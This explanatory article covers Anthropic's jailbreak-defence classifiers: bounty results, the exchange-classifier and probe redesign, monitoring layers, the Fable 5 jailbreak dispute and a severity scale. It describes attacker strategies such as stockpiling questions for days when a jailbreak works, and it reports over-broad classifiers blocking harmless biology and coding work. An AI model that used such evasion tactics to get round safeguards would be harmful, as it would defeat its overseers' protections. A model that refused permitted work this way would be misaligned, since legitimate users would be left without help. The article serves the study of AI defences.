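Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. One is that participants could find out whether an answer was good enough by submitting it to a grader, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions and see whether they worked. This difference is substantial for a novice, but less so for a trained chemist, who could judge many answers by reading them.

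The other reason is that Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could keep working against the same target. In a real deployment, it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them and retrain the classifiers when it finds a weakness. How much this helps depends on how quickly Anthropic notices an attack. The winning entrants needed most of a week and presumably had many attempts blocked, which would have given a monitoring team evidence to find. An attacker who already had a working jailbreak from elsewhere would leave much less evidence.

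In other respects, real attackers have it easier. They have no deadline, and they can look up the less sensitive parts of a process in a library and use the chatbot only for what they can't find there.

### Should partial jailbreaks count?

On the day Anthropic published the paper, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed its measure of success was a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a jailbreak that worked for only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

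The paper's threat model assumes that a non-expert needs reliable help with most steps of a long process, so answers to a few questions would not get such a person to a weapon. This is a good reply to Willison about novices, but his point still holds for anyone who lacks only one or two steps. The difficulty of the questions also matters, because a system that blocks help with nine steps but not the tenth may be safe or unsafe, depending on which step is hardest to learn elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing test questions that a malicious person would really need answered.

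Willison's criticism applies more to the headline than to the data, because the bounty paid for partial success and the paper gives how many questions were answered in each report. Anthropic's researchers later moved some way towards his view. In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues count "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that get a model to answer more than five of eight questions at half detail. The nine best reports from the original bounty, with at least seven answers out of ten, come close to that standard, but a summary that reported only "no universal jailbreak" would omit them.

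### One universal jailbreak or none?

Anthropic's accounts of these tests are easy to confuse. In a 2026 post about the successor system, Anthropic describes "a bug bounty program" in which attackers found one universal jailbreak, while the 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreaks in its bounty.

The post most likely refers to the February challenge, because that contest produced exactly one jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal, and HackerOne calls its prizes "bounty rewards". A further invitation-only bounty, which Anthropic described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), ran until 18 May 2025 and tested updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fits the post less well because Cunningham and colleagues report, in what appears to be the same programme, four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question at half detail.

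## Use in Claude, the costs and the 2026 redesign

### A precaution for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is a tier of safeguards in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases a model's protections on what it can do. ASL-3 combines measures against misuse, chiefly constitutional classifiers, with measures against theft of the model.

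The policy requires ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. But Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so it activated the safeguards as a precaution. It also wanted experience running them before a model definitely required them.

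At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the public challenge three months earlier had covered chemical weapons. Their constitution sorted uses into three categories: forbidden, clearly permitted, and possibly acceptable but relevant to the same threats.

Anthropic has since revised its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its newest model does not reach a second biology threshold, called CB-2. The new thresholds do not by themselves show that Anthropic dropped the ASL-3 label, because they describe a model's abilities, while ASL-3 refers to a set of protections.

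### The layers around the classifiers

Several other safeguards deal with attacks that get past the classifiers. More powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards, when speed no longer matters, so they cannot stop a reply but can reveal a jailbreak in use. Outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. A standing bounty offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from the classifiers. Anthropic vets applicants before granting an exemption and can withdraw it if it suspects misuse.

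When someone reports a jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on them. The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from previous red teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. But false positives on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. The later attacks came from the same red-teaming effort as the earlier ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method works less well on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

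### What Anthropic expected to go wrong

Anthropic warned that the deployed classifiers might be less robust than the ones in the public challenge, because they were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. In automated tests, the release candidate blocked 98.3 per cent of the successful attacks from the original bounty, compared with 93.1 per cent for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. Results on a fixed set of attacks may not predict how well the classifiers resist new ones.

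The bounty and other tests had already found several working jailbreaks. Most made Claude's answers much worse, though some degraded them less, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

Such gaps would matter less if an attacker needed help throughout a project of weeks or months, as Anthropic assumes. But an attacker could save up questions for a day when a jailbreak works. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without further help, though it considers this less likely. It also says its protection is weaker against people who need only a little guidance.

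### Reading the prompt and the reply together

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published the redesigned system, Constitutional Classifiers++. Kruthoff is not an author. The 2025 system checked prompts and replies separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. The redesign addressed this weakness.

Attacks on the old design often made the chatbot less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack and 32.3 per cent with the other. The researchers worried about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce the model's capability less.

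Their solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the reply in the context of its prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then rechecks the exchange every few tokens as the chatbot writes. The researchers needed no new training method, because the standard input classifier worked well when they gave it the reply too. But the exchange classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so running it took about 50 per cent more computation than running the old pair of classifiers.

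Human attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. A vulnerability was high-risk if the attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions. Four of the 13 attacks on the old design got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, but took 100 hours to find.

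### Screening cheaply first

To reduce the computation needed, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. A small one screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't bother the user, so the first stage can be fairly crude.

The small classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the large one, and passes about 10 per cent of traffic on to it. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost per exchange is 0.33 units for the small classifier and 0.10 for the large one, so the small classifier accounts for about 77 per cent of the total.

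The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. An updated large classifier with a more efficient processing pipeline cut compute threefold on its own, so the cascade reduced it further by less than a factor of two.

In the bounty, no single jailbreak got answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

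### A classifier made from Claude's own activations

A linear probe is a much cheaper first stage, because it reuses calculations that the chatbot makes anyway. While generating text, a language model produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives a score called a logit, *z*, which a standard formula converts into a probability of harm:

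*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

A logit of 0 means a probability of one half, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion per token.

One unusual token can produce a high logit by chance, so the researchers average the logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training. After training, they instead use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

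They also changed the loss so that it no longer pushes the score for a harmless beginning towards one half. The new loss gives each position *k* a weight that depends on its smoothed logit:

*L* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> · BCE(*y*, *p*<sub>*k*</sub>), where *w*<sub>*k*</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>*k*</sub>/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>*j*</sub>/τ</sup>

As before, *y* is the label of the whole exchange and BCE is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits, and the researchers set it to 1. For three positions with logits of −3, 0 and 3, the results are:

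| Smoothed logit | Weight | Weighted penalty if the exchange is harmful | Weighted penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.002 | 0.007 | Less than 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.046 | 2.897 |

If the exchange is harmful, the low score at the first position adds almost nothing to the loss, since the probe detects the harm later, but the high score at the third position adds a lot if the exchange is harmless. This suits a streaming classifier, because one false alarm is enough to stop a reply. For probes, the new loss worked better than the 2025 paper's gradual shift to the running maximum.

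The best probe let through about 1.4 per cent of attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. It did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as the large one, but wrongly flagged more scientific requests. Averaging the probe's logit with the large classifier's worked better than either alone, partly because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other.

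The final system uses the probe to screen all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two logits, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. But red teamers tested the whole system, so their results don't show how much of its resistance to jailbreaks comes from the probe.

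### How much better is the new system?

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. Here the old design's computing cost is set at 100:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
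| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest improvement. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the old design. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7 per cent in the 2025 paper. The percentage would be higher for a chatbot that needs less computation to run but uses the same classifiers.

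Anthropic also advertised an 87 per cent drop in refusals, but that compares the new system's 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper, a figure that was statistically uncertain and covered only chemical weapons. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, refusals fell from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent, or by about a third. The final system also refused more traffic than either intermediate system.

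The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month-long "shadow" deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, a trial that normally records a system's decisions without acting on them. Anthropic's announcement describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because one vulnerability is too few to rank the systems with confidence. A simple calculation, not from the paper, gives an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts at the last-generation rate, but also about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. That chance rises to nearly half at the rate of the exchange classifier or the cascade. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation assumes independent attempts, whereas real attackers refine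 the same idea repeatedly.

The test conditions also changed for the last two systems. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with grading rubrics, and shifted the rewards towards more universal and detailed attacks. The samples should have helped attackers, while lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged some reports. These figures therefore don't establish that the new system is the most robust of the four, though it may well be.

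### Fable 5 and the wide safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it calls safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and other subjects. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 per cent above, because a session can contain many queries and these classifiers covered more subjects.

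Anthropic deliberately chose a wide safety margin, so the classifiers also blocked requests that were probably harmless. At launch, they blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of affected biology questions was sometimes comically broad. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

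The fallback limited what Fable 5 could do. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model without these safeguards, did far better. But the classifiers kept that extra ability from defenders as well as attackers.

### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after the release, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of its kind of US export controls. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

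The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said officials had warned the company. He said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing that other models couldn't provide. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

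Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounties, went further and said that no jailbreak had occurred. Techzine reported that she claimed to be the only outside expert to have read the report. More than a hundred security experts called for an end to the ban. The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* quotes her argument that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster.

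Part of the dispute is about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic says the technique produced something its classifiers were supposed to block, but only as part of the safety margin. The safeguards can therefore have failed technically even though the result was ordinary defensive work. Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models is the best evidence that the failure did little harm.

While the controls were in force, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the controls ended, users therefore faced more interference with the kind of work Moussouris was defending.

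### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the initial level:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
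- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is automatically rated CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors add up the scores to get a level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposes one exceptionally dangerous flaw, or if no fix will be available soon.

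Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. By this rule, the technique in Amazon's report would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right.

This makes the scale useful for deciding whether withdrawing one model would reduce risk. But its baseline rises as other models improve. If several companies release equally dangerous models, a jailbreak of any one may score low even though attackers have become more capable.

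### Fewer false alarms, and a dispute about priorities

Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's "constitution" to allow more harmless uses, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier, much as in the 2025 method. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now trigger far fewer fallbacks, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger them. Anthropic concedes that professional biologists therefore can't yet use Fable 5 for research.

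Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic widened its cybersecurity safety margin because the model was more capable, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The safeguards still triggered more often than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though there may have been less serious ones.

The blogger paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the two share the same underlying model. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards. A model that refuses few requests can therefore still do noticeably worse on long technical tasks, where one false alarm may affect the whole result.

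The newest version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November and keeps strong safeguards in both fields. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that Anthropic's safety policy emphasises catastrophic harms over everyday ones. This broader criticism concerns the company's priorities rather than the classifiers' accuracy, and wider access for vetted users does not address it. The classifiers' narrow scope has a practical reason, since covering more kinds of harm would usually mean more false positives, but a classifier that reliably blocks help with biological weapons still does nothing about everyday harms.
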